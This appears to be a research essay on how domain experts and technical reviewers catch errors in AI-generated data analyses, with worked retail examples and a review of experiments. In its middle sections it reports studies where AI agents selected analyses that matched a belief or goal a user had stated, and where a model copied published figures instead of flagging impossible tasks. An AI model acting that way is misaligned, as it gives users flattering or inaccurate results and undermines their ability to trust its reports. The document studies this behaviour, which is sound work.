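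The evidence that surprise helped is therefore suggestive at best. The combined estimate is compatible with anything from no effect to a gain of about 2.8 points. Ferman and Finamor had also planned to use only the first state, and saw the value of the second after running the experiment. However, an earlier pilot with a different employer, described in their registered plan (Ferman and Finamor, 2022), pointed to a larger effect. Among its 247 candidates, 8% caught the error when the result was as expected, and a surprising result added 6.7 points (p = 0.107).

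The main experiment shows much more clearly that about nine in ten applicants missed the error even when it gave the effect the wrong sign. They could run a regression and were trying to get a job. Some may have noticed that −0.16 was odd and decided that the programme had backfired, which isn't absurd, because a new trial can disagree with six earlier ones. Applicants wrote down their interpretations, but Ferman and Finamor don't report them. If some did reason this way, they explained the surprising result instead of checking it, much as the manager could persuade herself that 13.5 million was a record quarter.

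The correct answer, an effect near zero, was also surprising because it lay outside the range that most applicants expected. The false +0.15 was within that range, so an applicant who judged the two by plausibility alone would have preferred the wrong one.

Ferman and Finamor's main concern is that selective checking could bias research towards expected findings. At the rates they measured, the bias would be small. Out of 500 errors that produced expected results, 461 would go undetected, compared with 454 out of 500 that produced surprising results. The bias would be much larger where surprise usually led people to the error, because most undetected errors would then be ones that produced expected results.

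### Which skills helped

The World Bank also tested applicants' coding and their knowledge of impact evaluation, the statistical methods for measuring what a programme achieves. Ferman and Finamor scored the opening questions of their own data task, which asked for counts, averages and a simple regression. The table shows how often applicants caught the error when the first result was as expected, including applicants who failed to run the regression.

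| Test | Below-median score | Above-median score |
|---|---|---|
| Opening data questions | 3.9% | 9.6% |
| Coding | 6.2% | 9.7% |
| Impact evaluation | 8.7% | 6.3% |

The last two rows don't compare technical skill with domain knowledge, because the impact-evaluation test measured statistical skill rather than knowledge of education. Both gaps could also be due to chance. If about half of each group saw the expected result first, the p-values are roughly 0.18 for coding and 0.34 for impact evaluation.

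Ferman and Finamor tested whether a surprising result helped high scorers more than low scorers and found no clear difference for coding (p = 0.32) or impact evaluation (p = 0.64). A surprising result added an estimated 1.1 points among the better coders and nothing among the others, so there is no sign that coding skill protects people from checking selectively.

Scores on the opening data questions better predicted who would catch the error. Even among applicants who could run a regression, 11.3% of those who scored above the median caught it, compared with 4.3% of those below, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. Practice at handling data may explain the gap. Ordinary care may also explain it, since someone who reads instructions closely will get more of the opening questions right and is also more likely to read the data dictionary.

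Applicants were checking their own code, so the results may not apply to people reviewing an AI's work. A self-service user might doubt a tool more readily than an applicant doubts her own work. But the user might also never open the data dictionary, and without it she would be unlikely to know what a 99 meant.

### The gorilla in the data

Expectations can also affect which parts of the data people look at. In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) gave students invented data on the body mass index and daily steps of 1,786 people. Plotting steps against body mass index revealed a picture of a waving gorilla. They asked one group of students to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women took different numbers of steps on average, and to report anything else the group could conclude. They asked the other group only what it concluded from the data.

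Students without hypotheses were more likely to find the gorilla, with an odds ratio of 4.8. Yanai and Lercher describe them as almost five times more likely, but that treats the odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. If 30% of the students with hypotheses had found it, an odds ratio of 4.8 would mean that 67% of the others did, a little more than twice the share. The comparison included only 33 students (p = 0.034).

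The experiment is about narrow tasks more than expectations, because the students didn't need to believe any of the hypotheses. They could test all three without plotting the data, and many never plotted it. It is still relevant to self-service users, who usually ask for one number and may never see the data behind it.

Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, objected that nobody can explore data without some expectation of what might matter. They compared the experiment to a magician's misdirection and argued that a gorilla has no more bearing on a study of exercise and weight than a gorilla-shaped cloud has on a meteorologist's work. They cited an experiment in which 83% of radiologists looking for nodules in lung scans missed a gorilla 48 times the size of a nodule, and suggested that radiologists told to look for something unusual would have seen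 it.

The objection about relevance is weaker when the aim is to catch errors. A gorilla in a plot of health data is strong evidence that someone made the data up, and an analyst who misses it will report findings based on fabricated data.

Yanai and Lercher accepted in their answer, *The data-hypothesis conversation*, that open-ended exploration leads to many false ideas, which for a reviewer would mean false alarms. Felin and colleagues responded in *Data bias* (2021) with an example from heart rhythm research. In 1979, researchers found an electrical current that behaved almost exactly as their model predicted but didn't reverse direction when they expected it to. Many currents in the body behave like that, so only someone with the model in mind would have found this one strange.

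But an expectation helps only with what a person looks at. Every student could presumably recognize a gorilla and knew that one doesn't belong in health data, but those who never made the plot had no chance to use that knowledge.

### When the tool knows what the user expects

When a result matches a reviewer's own independent estimate, she has some reason to trust it, since two independent mistakes will often disagree. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate in view. According to Hugie and colleagues, the experts gave inaccurate AI estimates more weight when these agreed with their own initial errors.

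An AI tool may not be independent if the user has told it what she expects. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave each AI agent one of two opposing beliefs about a research question, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and didn't ask for any particular result. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and chose one to report. Agents tended to report results that matched the belief they had been given, and on immigration the gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with people's attitudes.

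The agents' reasoning resembled selective checking. Two agents with opposite beliefs got nearly the same negative estimate from a simple model. The one that expected a negative effect treated the estimate as evidence, while the other blamed differences between countries and planned a model to adjust for them.

A reviewer would have had trouble objecting to either analysis. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the reports. Human experts assessed 40 of the reports, and for 31 of those, most of the experts agreed. When several methods are defensible, checking the procedure can show that the chosen method is sound but not why the agent preferred it.

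*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* examined the same immigration question but found that telling agents the researcher held an anti-immigration view changed their methods without changing their overall estimates or conclusions. An explicit instruction to look for supporting results, however, raised the share of Claude Code's runs that supported the hypothesis from 10% to 90%, even though the estimates hardly changed.

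The studies used different models and prompts, but the length of the search may also matter. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first of ten rounds and diverged as they continued. They then widened the gap by choosing to report a result that suited their beliefs. A quick query about revenue gives a tool less room for this than a long investigation into whether advertising works. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) also reports that models' analytical conclusions can shift towards a user's stated goals, so a manager could influence the answer just by saying she hopes to justify a bigger advertising budget.

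This kind of influence makes an expected result less informative. In the earlier example, 82 of the 100 analyses looked as expected and six of those were wrong, so the manager could be about 93% confident in a result that didn't surprise her. Suppose instead that her expectation influences the tool so strongly that 19 of the 20 wrong results look as expected. She then sees 95 unsurprising results, of which 19 are wrong, so her confidence in one of them should be 80%, the same as before she looked.

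Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that evidence selected to fit a person's current guess will make even a perfectly logical person surer of the guess without bringing them closer to the truth. They had 557 people try to discover a hidden rule with help from an AI. An ordinary language model made people less likely to find the rule and more confident in their answers, to about the same degree as a model the researchers had told to be agreeable.

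### Errors that call for a check without a surprise

A well-informed person can catch an error that moves a result far from what she expects, provided she looks for the cause, but her expectation hides an error that moves the result towards it. Ferman and Finamor point out that this is especially dangerous when analysts expect to find nothing. For example, the retailer might test its advertising analysis on regions where it didn't advertise, expecting no effect. If the tool had scrambled the region codes, the test would probably still show no effect, and the manager would take the result as reassurance.

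Someone should therefore go through the procedure, even if the result is unsurprising, when the business has recently changed, when the user told the tool what she hoped to find, or when an expected answer would settle an expensive decision. They should also do so for a query that will run every week, because people can gradually come to see an error in its results as normal. Surprise is also little help with a measure the company has never calculated before, because nobody has much idea what value to expect.

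Whether an expectation reveals an error also depends on what the expectation is about. Applicants at the World Bank had an expectation about the programme's effect, and the false +0.15 matched it. But they could also have expected that no test score would exceed 6, and every dataset with the 99s left in violated that, whichever sign the effect had. *Inside Out* proposes writing such assumptions into the analysis as checks. A computer can then apply them every time, even when the final number looks fine. At the retailer, a check that each order number appears only once before the tool adds up revenue would catch the faulty join whether the quarter was terrible or normal. Catching the refund problem would require another check, written by somebody who knew about the refunds.

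## Whether AI can supply the knowledge the reviewer lacks

An AI tool can write a check for repeated order numbers in seconds, and someone could tell it about refunds too. If AI can check code and statistics reliably, the manager may not need a programmer, and her main contribution is her knowledge of the business. If AI can also learn what her company means by revenue, she may have less to add than she thinks. But an AI reviewer may miss the same things as the AI that did the analysis, and then people would still have to supply both technical and business knowledge.

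### Researchers with and without ChatGPT

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment that measured error detection directly, though with models that are now old (GPT-4 and GPT-4o). The experiment randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events between February and November 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science study, look for errors in its code and data, and propose further tests. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to let ChatGPT lead. Members of these last teams weren't supposed to look at the article, code or data themselves.

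An error counted as major if it could affect the claims the study was testing, for example by distorting the outcome variable.

| | No AI (33 teams) | With ChatGPT (35 teams) | ChatGPT led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Teams that used ChatGPT did much better at reproducing results than teams that followed it, but the teams that used it found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without AI (p = 0.006 after adjusting for the event, software and seniority). The gap was largest for errors in the regressions, at about 0.6 errors per team (p = 0.07), and close to zero for errors in preparing the data. The differences in minor errors could be due to chance. False alarms didn't differ significantly either, so the teams without AI weren't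 just objecting to more things.

All the participants were researchers, so the experiment can't compare domain knowledge with technical skill. It does show that neither helps much when someone can't see the material. The ChatGPT-led teams had much the same training as the others but were in roughly the position of a self-service user. None of the teams did well, though, and on average they missed about 85% of the errors the organisers already knew about.

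Among teams that used ChatGPT, those with more AI experience found their first errors sooner, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.07). Teams using Stata, a statistics program, found significantly more major errors than teams using R, a programming language for statistics. Participants chose their software and the two groups checked different studies, so this difference doesn't show that Stata users are better reviewers.

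### What stronger models still get wrong

Models have improved since 2024. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 the data and code from 54 papers. Working alone, it completed 93.4% of 221 tasks correctly, and got every task right for 78.0% of the papers. The 2024 experiment used different papers and rules, so 37% and 93.4% aren't directly comparable, but the improvement is clearly large. Newer models have since overtaken Opus 4.6.

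An AI can reproduce a result without finding the errors in it. If a study's code joins two tables wrongly, a perfect reproduction repeats the mistake. Alizadeh and colleagues also included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code were missing. Opus 4.6 recognised all of these when it had only the data and code. When it could also read the published paper, it recognised only 63.3% and tended to copy the published figure for the rest.

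The July 2026 benchmark *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* gives a better idea of which mistakes remain because it classifies each wrong answer by its first error.

| Error type | What the model does | Invented example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Misunderstands what the question covers | Reports all regions when the manager asked about one |
| Variable | Uses the wrong columns | Uses the order date instead of the delivery date |
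| Function | Chooses or applies the wrong method | Averages the regions' averages without weighting them by size |
| Relationship | Misjudges whether or how things are related | Credits advertising with the Christmas rush |
| Conclusion | Concludes more than the analysis supports | Calls a difference real when it could easily be chance |

Small models often used the wrong columns. Two versions of Llama, an open model, made these variable errors at rates often above 30% on questions where such an error was possible. Stronger models made fewer scope and variable errors but still made function and relationship errors. GPT-5.4 mostly made function errors, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer of those and more relationship errors. GPT-5.4 scored highest on open-ended questions, at 58.3%.

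The benchmark doesn't show that domain errors are disappearing. Its datasets, most of them invented, had clear descriptions of their contents, so choosing the right column was far easier than finding the right data among OpenAI's 70,000 datasets. The persistent errors may not last. After training on similar questions, the smallest Llama model went from 5.0% correct to 55.3%, close to the best score.

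When models use generic procedures on biological data that call for specialised ones, catching the error often takes both statistical skill and domain knowledge. Suppose a laboratory gives a drug to three mice, leaves three others untreated, and measures the size of 100 cells from each mouse. A standard test treats these as 600 independent measurements, but cells from the same mouse tend to be alike. If half of the variation in cell size is between mice, the test will report a significant effect about four times in five even when the drug does nothing. A biologist would know that the cells resemble each other but might not know that the test assumes independence. A statistician would know that, but might not realise from a table of 600 rows that the cells came from only six animals.

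Relationship errors can be just as difficult. In the advertising example, someone has to combine the manager's knowledge of Christmas with a statistician's knowledge of what can distort a comparison.

### AI as the reviewer

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested AI review on 280 small tables of scientific data, each with a description of its columns and units. Half contained one planted fault. GPT-5.6 Terra read each table four times and flagged 46.4% of the faulty tables and 2.9% of the clean ones. If 20 of every 100 tables were faulty, about 80% of the tables it flagged would be faulty, as would about 12% of the tables it accepted.

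That compares well with human peer reviewers of research papers, who found between a quarter and a third of planted errors, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). The tasks are very different, however. GPT-5.6 Terra noticed that three atoms whose radii spanned 135 picometres couldn't have an average radius of 1.6, since the largest atom alone would bring the average to at least 45. But it flagged none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows, the kind of error that the retailer's faulty join produces.

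It also flagged none of the 20 tables in which Dong had shuffled the outcome column. Every value in a shuffled column is normal but no longer matches the rest of its row. One of the original datasets was about concrete, and an engineer who knows that concrete hardens with age might notice that the relationship had vanished, but only if she plotted it.

Ordinary code did better than the AI reviewer overall. Dong wrote fixed checks based on the tables' documentation, and these flagged 65.7% of the faulty tables and no clean ones. The checks and the AI together flagged 80.0% of the faulty tables, with no more false alarms than the AI alone.

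The choice of AI reviewer matters a lot. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 67 of the 140 clean tables, often because it miscounted rows or wrongly reported a missing column. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), one system found about 71% of 177 errors planted in astrophysics papers and another found 41%. Reviewers of code also tend to raise more false alarms. Dong cites a test by Chelate and Heuer in which AI reviewers caught nearly all the planted flaws in statistical scripts but objected to 17% to 50% of the correct scripts. A self-service user who can't read code would have trouble telling which objections to ignore.

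Dong's tests on general programming tasks suggest a limit that better models may not remove. AI reviewers from three model families all missed the same 57 faulty programs. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of these, the written instructions didn't settle the right answer. One of the raters had also run the study, so they weren't independent, but the explanation makes sense. An AI reviewer can't detect that a query ignores the retailer's refund rule if nobody has given it the rule.

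### When one AI checks another

Some UK business leaders already use AI to check AI outputs, according to a survey by the research company GWI described in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026). In the survey, 56% said they had relied on AI for an important decision and later found that its information was incorrect or misleading. The figure covers AI insights of every kind, not just data analyses, and includes only mistakes that were discovered.

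A second AI is most useful if it overlooks different things from the first. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer, not just a different one.

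Adding more AI reviewers may help less than it seems to. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a panel of nine AI judges whose errors coincided so often that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes. If every pair of judges has the same error correlation *r*, nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8*r*) independent ones. For this to equal two, *r* must be about 0.44. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.5 independent ones.

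AI can also help a person review instead of replacing them. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, built an AI research system that keeps a detailed record of its work, and an AI auditor that can search the record. They tested the auditor on 50 claims, 25 of which they had altered to exaggerate the results, and measured its F1 score. This score combines the share of altered claims caught with the share of objections that are correct, and a perfect reviewer scores 1. The auditor scored 0.965 with the full record but only 0.268 with the report alone. Objecting to every claim would have scored 0.67, so without the record the auditor must have missed most of the altered claims.

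Queen and colleagues then asked eight people to find planted errors in a research paper within an hour. The four who had the AI auditor found an average of 3.50 errors, compared with 0.25 for the four who had only the paper and code. Those with the auditor could also use the full research record, which may explain part of the difference. The planted errors misreported what the code or record showed, so finding them depended more on comparing documents than on understanding the science.

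People still corrected the AI. After one reviewer pointed to evidence in a figure, the auditor withdrew a false alarm. An economist using the main system to study home insurance noticed that it made stronger assumptions than a descriptive study normally would and was starting to make causal claims, which is much the same mistake as crediting advertising with Christmas sales.

### Giving the model the definitions

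If a domain error comes from not knowing a rule, someone can write the rule down. Companies often do this in a semantic layer, which *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes as a formal mapping between business terms and database tables. The layer can record what counts as revenue and which joins are allowed.

Ye (2026), in *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, measured how much written definitions help an AI answer questions about a payments company's data. In the company's table of fees, an empty cell means the fee applies to every case. A programmer would normally take it to mean the value is unknown, and would get a plausible but wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 37.0% of the hard questions correctly when given only the database's structure, and 77.4% when it could look up definitions. About 14 points of that gain came from the lookup tools and the instruction to use them,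 and the other 26 from the definitions themselves.

However, having the information wasn't enough. When Ye pasted the company's whole manual into the model's instructions, the model answered only 50.3% of questions correctly. It applied every relevant fee condition in 4% of its queries, compared with 98% when it could look up one rule at a time. People in the marketing surveys and the Moses experiments likewise failed to use facts they had.

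The definitions also helped much more with some questions than others. On 176 questions that the definitions could answer directly, accuracy rose from 31.8% to 94.9%. On 148 that required further reasoning, such as what would happen if a fee changed, it rose only from 41.2% to 56.1%. On the 38 hard questions that weren't about fees, the model got 11 right with the definitions and 14 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

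Other studies found smaller gains. In a test by the data company dbt, cited in *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026), 72.7% of answers were correct with a semantic layer and 64.5% with direct SQL. *GROUND* (2026) cites a study in which adding a short document of definitions raised scores by 17 to 23 points, and the three models tested with it did not differ significantly. All these figures measure task success, so they suggest that definitions prevent domain errors, but not that a model with definitions would catch them in someone else's analysis.

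Someone also has to get the definitions right. Ye had an existing manual but still had to choose an interpretation for seven definitions that it left ambiguous. The retailer would have to decide, for example, whether a refund in April reduces revenue for March. Some facts are never written in a manual, such as the biologist's knowledge that an antibody had run out. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* examined errors that still kept agents from matching some published results, and found that they came mostly from gaps or inconsistencies in what the original study had published, rather than from a lack of ability.

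### Which knowledge is gaining value

Nobody appears to have followed reviewers over several years as their tools improved, so any claim about a trend is an inference. The ability to read code line by line is probably becoming less useful for catching errors. AI reviewers and fixed checks can find many implementation errors, and the Claude Code users Hitzig and colleagues studied already made only about 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. But technical people also know which checks to ask for. Dong's AI reviewer read 20 tables with duplicated rows, four times each, without flagging a problem, so a user who relied on it would still need to know that joins can duplicate orders.

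Statistical skill seems to be remaining more useful than domain knowledge as models improve. Function and relationship errors persisted in stronger models, and the weighting mistakes that Perrett and colleagues found in AI-written scripts are of this kind. AI also makes it easy to try many analyses and report the most impressive one. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) warns that an agent's own caution about this gives no statistical guarantee. It proposes rerunning the agent on random parts of the data to estimate how often it chooses an analysis because the result looks good. Software can run this check, but a person has to recognise when it is needed.

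AI's ability to supply domain knowledge depends on whether someone has written that knowledge down. A model can learn general facts about retail from public sources, and the retailer's refund rule from a good set of definitions. The manager may therefore do more good by writing the rule down than by looking for violations of it. Suppose 100 queries a year depend on the rule, and the tool breaks it in 30 of them when it has no written definition. If the manager catches 40% of those mistakes, she misses 18. If she writes the rule down and the tool then follows it 95% of the time, only five queries are wrong before she checks any.

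With fewer domain errors left to catch, the break-even calculation would shift towards the technical reviewer. But the manager's knowledge would become more important again whenever the business changed. If the retailer began offering store credit instead of refunds, the written rule might no longer fit. An AI analyst and an AI reviewer that both relied on it would then make the same mistake, and their agreement would look like confirmation to anyone who hadn't heard about the change.

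## What follows for people who analyse data with AI and cannot read code

The manager may be the first to hear about the store credit, but she can't read the query that still applies the old rule. Many people are now in her position. Spotify's *Encoding Your Domain Expert* (2026) reports that more than 2,100 employees have used the company's AI data assistant since August 2025, and that over a quarter of them had never written SQL. The assistant shows its query and sources with every answer, but that does little for people who can't read the query.

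### What a user can check without code

The manager can check a result's size, its definition, the rows that went into it, and whether it matches a total she already trusts. Size alone won't reveal the refunds, so she would have to ask which orders the tool counted as revenue.

Looking at rows helps if she asks for the right ones. If 35% of orders shipped in two parcels and she asks for every row belonging to ten orders, sorted by order number, the chance that at least one order appears twice is 1 − 0.65¹⁰, or 99%. Ten rows picked at random from a long table would almost never include both copies of the same order. She can spot refunds only if the list includes order status. If the retailer refunded 5% of orders, ten random rows would include a refund 40% of the time, and 50 rows would 92% of the time. However, she can find only what the tool wrongly included, because orders it wrongly left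 out aren't in the list.

Without help, someone who can't read code can't confirm that the code matches its description, that a join is correct when the total looks normal, or that the tool handled missing values properly. They also can't judge whether a statistical method answers their question, or tell how many methods the tool tried before reporting one.

Someone new to the data is much worse off. A marketing assistant in his first week doesn't know what a normal quarter looks like, whether refunds count, or which report to trust, and he can't read code. AI tools are especially attractive to people like him. GitHub's *How we built an internal data analytics agent* (2026) lists helping teams get started on unfamiliar datasets as one of the agent's benefits. However, GitHub intends the agent for exploring questions, not for official reporting.

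The table shows how five measures would deal with the retailer's three errors. Researchers have tested some of these measures, but mostly not on people reviewing AI-generated analyses.

| Measure | Duplicated orders | Refunds counted as sales | Advertising credited with Christmas sales | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write down an expected range first | Catches it | Misses it | Little help | Experiments with auditors and chart readers |
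| Make the tool use agreed definitions | Prevents it, if the definitions cover shipments | Prevents it | No help | Tests of AI accuracy |
| Compare with a trusted total | Catches it | Catches it | No help | Company practice |
| Show steps and intermediate tables | Catches it, if the tables show row counts | Catches it, if a step mentions order status | May prompt a question about the season | Small studies with mixed results |
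| Ask a technical reviewer | Probably catches it | Misses it, unless someone explains the refund rule | Catches it, if the reviewer knows statistics | Indirect |

### Writing down a range before seeing the result

The manager's 84% chance of objecting to 13.5 million is based on the assumption that the tool's answer didn't affect her idea of a normal quarter. In practice, people often see the answer first, and seeing it can change what they think they would have guessed.

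Pike, Curtis and Chui (2013) tested the consequences in *How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors' Application and Performance of Analytical Procedures?* They asked 59 auditors, with four years' experience on average, to estimate a company's gross profit from its earlier accounts. The company had reported $20.0 million, which was $1 million too high because management hadn't updated its cost figures. The researchers showed this figure to 31 auditors before they made their estimates and to the other 28 afterwards. Everyone was then told that their manager wanted the rise in profit investigated. They received five possible explanations, with evidence on each, and chose the best one.

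Of the auditors who made their estimates before seeing the figure, 54% chose the right explanation, compared with 13% of those who saw the figure first. Picking at random would have given 20%. Most of the auditors who saw the figure first chose an innocent explanation, such as cheaper raw materials.

Seeing the figure also moved the average estimate from $18.1 million to $19.7 million, about 85% of the way to the reported profit. If the manager's expectation moved the same proportion of the way towards 13.5 million, it would reach about 13.0 million and she would see nothing odd. She knows her company better than the auditors knew theirs, so the effect on her would probably be smaller.

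The experiment couldn't measure false alarms, because every auditor saw a misstated profit. The correct profit, $19.0 million, was well above the average estimate of the auditors who hadn't seen the reported figure, so some auditors might have objected to the correct figure too. The auditors also had the right explanation in front of them, whereas the manager would have to think of split shipments herself or ask someone who could.

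Predicting first has also helped people read charts. In *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues, 2023), 80 online participants used small samples of data to judge 16 relationships, such as whether longer films earn more. Six of the 16 charts showed a misleading pattern. People who drew the trend they expected before seeing the data were right 54% of the time, compared with 44.5% for those who didn't.

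But the researchers had chosen the "true" relationships to match what an earlier group of participants believed, so people who trusted common beliefs were bound to do well. At a company where everyone wrongly believes that advertising works, trusting common beliefs could lead people to reject a correct result.

Predictions also take time. *Data Prophecy* (Koonchanok, Baser and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of 24 people with experience of data analysis, found that those who could sketch their predictions paid more attention to discrepancies but inspected fewer charts and made fewer discoveries. How a tool displays the prediction may matter too. *Explaining the Gap* (Kim, Reinecke and Hullman, 2017) found that people remembered data better after predicting part of it and seeing the difference on a chart, but not when they did the same with text. Predicting also made no difference for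 the most familiar data, on fast-food calories. The experiment measured memory, though, and people who already know the figures may still need a prediction to notice that one of them is wrong.

With the precision assumed earlier, the manager's range would be about 8.2 to 12.2 million, which rules out 13.5 million. The newcomer's range of about 3.7 to 27 million would rule out very little, so this measure is mainly useful to people who know the figures. The manager should write her range before she sees the answer, since Pike and colleagues cite evidence that instructions alone don't remove the bias. She should also leave it out of her request, because including it may shift the tool's answer towards what she expects.

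### Agreed definitions that the tool must use

Written definitions improve an AI tool's answers, as the last section described. A semantic layer also puts some of the tool's choices into words, which helps people who can't read code. When the manager asks for revenue by delivery region, the model selects "net revenue" and "delivery region" from a list of agreed terms. Ordinary software then writes the SQL, including the refund filter and the approved join. The model can still select the wrong term or dates, but the manager can read "net revenue, by delivery region, July to September" and object.

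A semantic layer can also replace a wrong answer with no answer. Ganz and Perigaud, who work for dbt Labs, which makes a semantic layer, write in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL* (2026) that semantic layers and direct SQL fail in very different ways. In dbt Labs' *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)* (2026), the semantic layer got none of the questions that needed undefined joins right because it couldn't express those joins, while a model writing its own SQL could attempt them. If nobody at the retailer had defined how orders relate to shipments, a tool restricted to the semantic layer couldn't have produced the 13.5 million, and the manager would have known that she didn't have an answer.

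Giving a model a document of definitions may improve accuracy more than choosing a different model. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau, 2026) tested three leading models with and without such a document. Nearly all of the significant variation in accuracy came from the document, not from the choice of model. The test used 100 questions about retail data, according to Cube's *Why semantic layers make LLM analytics reliable*. Cube released the test and sells semantic layers, so it has an interest in the result.

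*How Anthropic enables self-service data analytics with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude never got more than 21% of the company's own test questions right without written guidance on which data to use and how to use it. With the guidance, it got more than 95% right. By far the most common failure was choosing the wrong table, column or definition when several looked plausible.

These are mostly domain errors. If they are just as common elsewhere, the break-even calculation favours the domain expert for routine questions. But Anthropic's account has little information about method errors, because it mainly covers questions with a single correct answer. The company says automating such questions frees its data scientists for work like causal modelling, which the advertising question requires.

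Definitions also need updating. Anthropic's accuracy fell from about 95% to 65% in a month because the guidance wasn't updated when the data changed. The company now expects people who change a table to update its description at the same time.

AI hasn't proved good at writing the definitions itself. When Anthropic had a model derive them from tables and past queries, the results looked plausible but preserved the ambiguities that the company was trying to remove. Spotify took queries from its data scientists' history, paired each with the question it answered, and asked experts which pairs the assistant should learn from. The experts accepted only 12.5%. Some of the rejected queries used the wrong table, and others were correct but would have taught the assistant a bad habit. So the manager still has to state the refund rule, even if someone else turns it into code.

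GitHub checks its agent by testing changes against questions with known answers. Spotify shows its assistant's conversations and queries to the experts responsible for each subject. Anthropic adds a note to each answer showing where the data came from, how recent it is and who is responsible for it. If the note shows that the tool went outside the agreed definitions, the user should be more cautious.

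Anthropic also requires a person to approve anything intended for its leadership. It admits that it has no robust solution for plausible wrong answers that nobody questions. Its staff collect users' corrections to improve the tool, but these cover only errors that somebody noticed. None of the three companies reports how often users catch a wrong answer.

### Comparing with a trusted total

The manager's simplest check may be to compare the tool's total with the one in the finance department's accounts. If finance reports 10.0 million, both 13.5 and 10.5 million are plainly wrong. The comparison also works in a terrible quarter. If the faulty join turns 7.4 million into a reassuring 10.0 million, finance still reports 7.4 million.

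Comparing a total in the AI's analysis with a trusted total is a plausibility check that accepts a much narrower range of answers than anyone could set from memory. A newcomer can also do it if someone tells them which total to trust and whether it excludes refunds.

If finance hasn't closed the quarter yet, the manager can ask the tool to run the same query on an earlier quarter and compare the result with finance's figure. This would expose the faulty join if the retailer was already splitting orders then, but not if it started more recently.

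A total that matches a trusted report doesn't prove that the details are right. If the tool groups orders by billing address instead of delivery address, it might report 4.4, 3.3 and 2.3 million for three regions when the correct figures are 4.0, 3.5 and 2.5 million. Both sets add up to 10.0 million. The comparison also can't reveal an error if the trusted report comes from the same faulty query, and many new questions have no trusted total.

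Anthropic checks the main figures in each business area against an approved dashboard every day. This shows the practice is feasible, but the company doesn't say how many errors the checks catch.

### Showing steps and intermediate tables

Researchers have also tried to make the procedure itself easier to follow. In 2024, Kazemitabaar and colleagues presented two tools in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*. One worked step by step and showed the AI's assumptions beside the code for each step. The other set out all the assumptions first, then a plan, then the code. Users could edit any of these. Eighteen people who tried both tools and an ordinary chat interface reported that the new tools made it easier to check and correct the AI.

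People can find a check easier without catching more errors. When Virk and Liu separated an AI's methods into steps for marketing professionals, the change clearly helped them catch only one of the flaws.

Intermediate tables may be more useful to the manager than a list of steps, because they show what the code did, while the list is only the tool's description of it. If the tool reports 100,000 orders before it adds delivery regions and 135,000 afterwards, she can ask where the extra 35,000 came from without knowing SQL, as long as she knows that adding a region shouldn't create orders. The check also requires the tool to take the counts from the actual tables. Showing intermediate tables seems sensible but, like the sorted list of orders, it hasn't been tested directly with people who can't code.

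### Adding a technical reviewer

If domain experts and technical reviewers catch different errors, a company could use both. In the invented example from section four, the domain expert finds 60% of domain errors and 20% of implementation errors, while the technical reviewer finds 30% and 50%. Each catches 40% of all errors when the two types are equally common.

Suppose both review every analysis and their misses are independent. Both miss a domain error 28% of the time (0.4 × 0.7), so together they catch 72%. Both miss an implementation error 40% of the time (0.8 × 0.5), so together they catch 60%. With an even mix of errors, they catch 66% overall.

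Shared blind spots reduce the gain. Perhaps nobody has told either reviewer about the store credit. Let *v* be the share of errors that at least one of them has any chance of seeing, and let *p* and *q* be their detection rates across all errors of that kind. If their misses are otherwise independent, the pair catches

*p* + *q* − *pq* / *v*.

| Reviewers | Domain errors caught | Implementation errors caught | Even mix |
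|---|---|---|---|
| Either one alone | 60% or 30% | 20% or 50% | 40% |
| Both, independent misses | 72% | 60% | 66% |
| Both, with 30% of each kind invisible to both | 64% | 56% | 60% |
| Both, with as much overlap as possible | 60% | 50% | 55% |

In the last row, the reviewer who is weaker on a kind of error finds none that the stronger one missed. The pair still catches more errors than either person alone because each is stronger on one kind.

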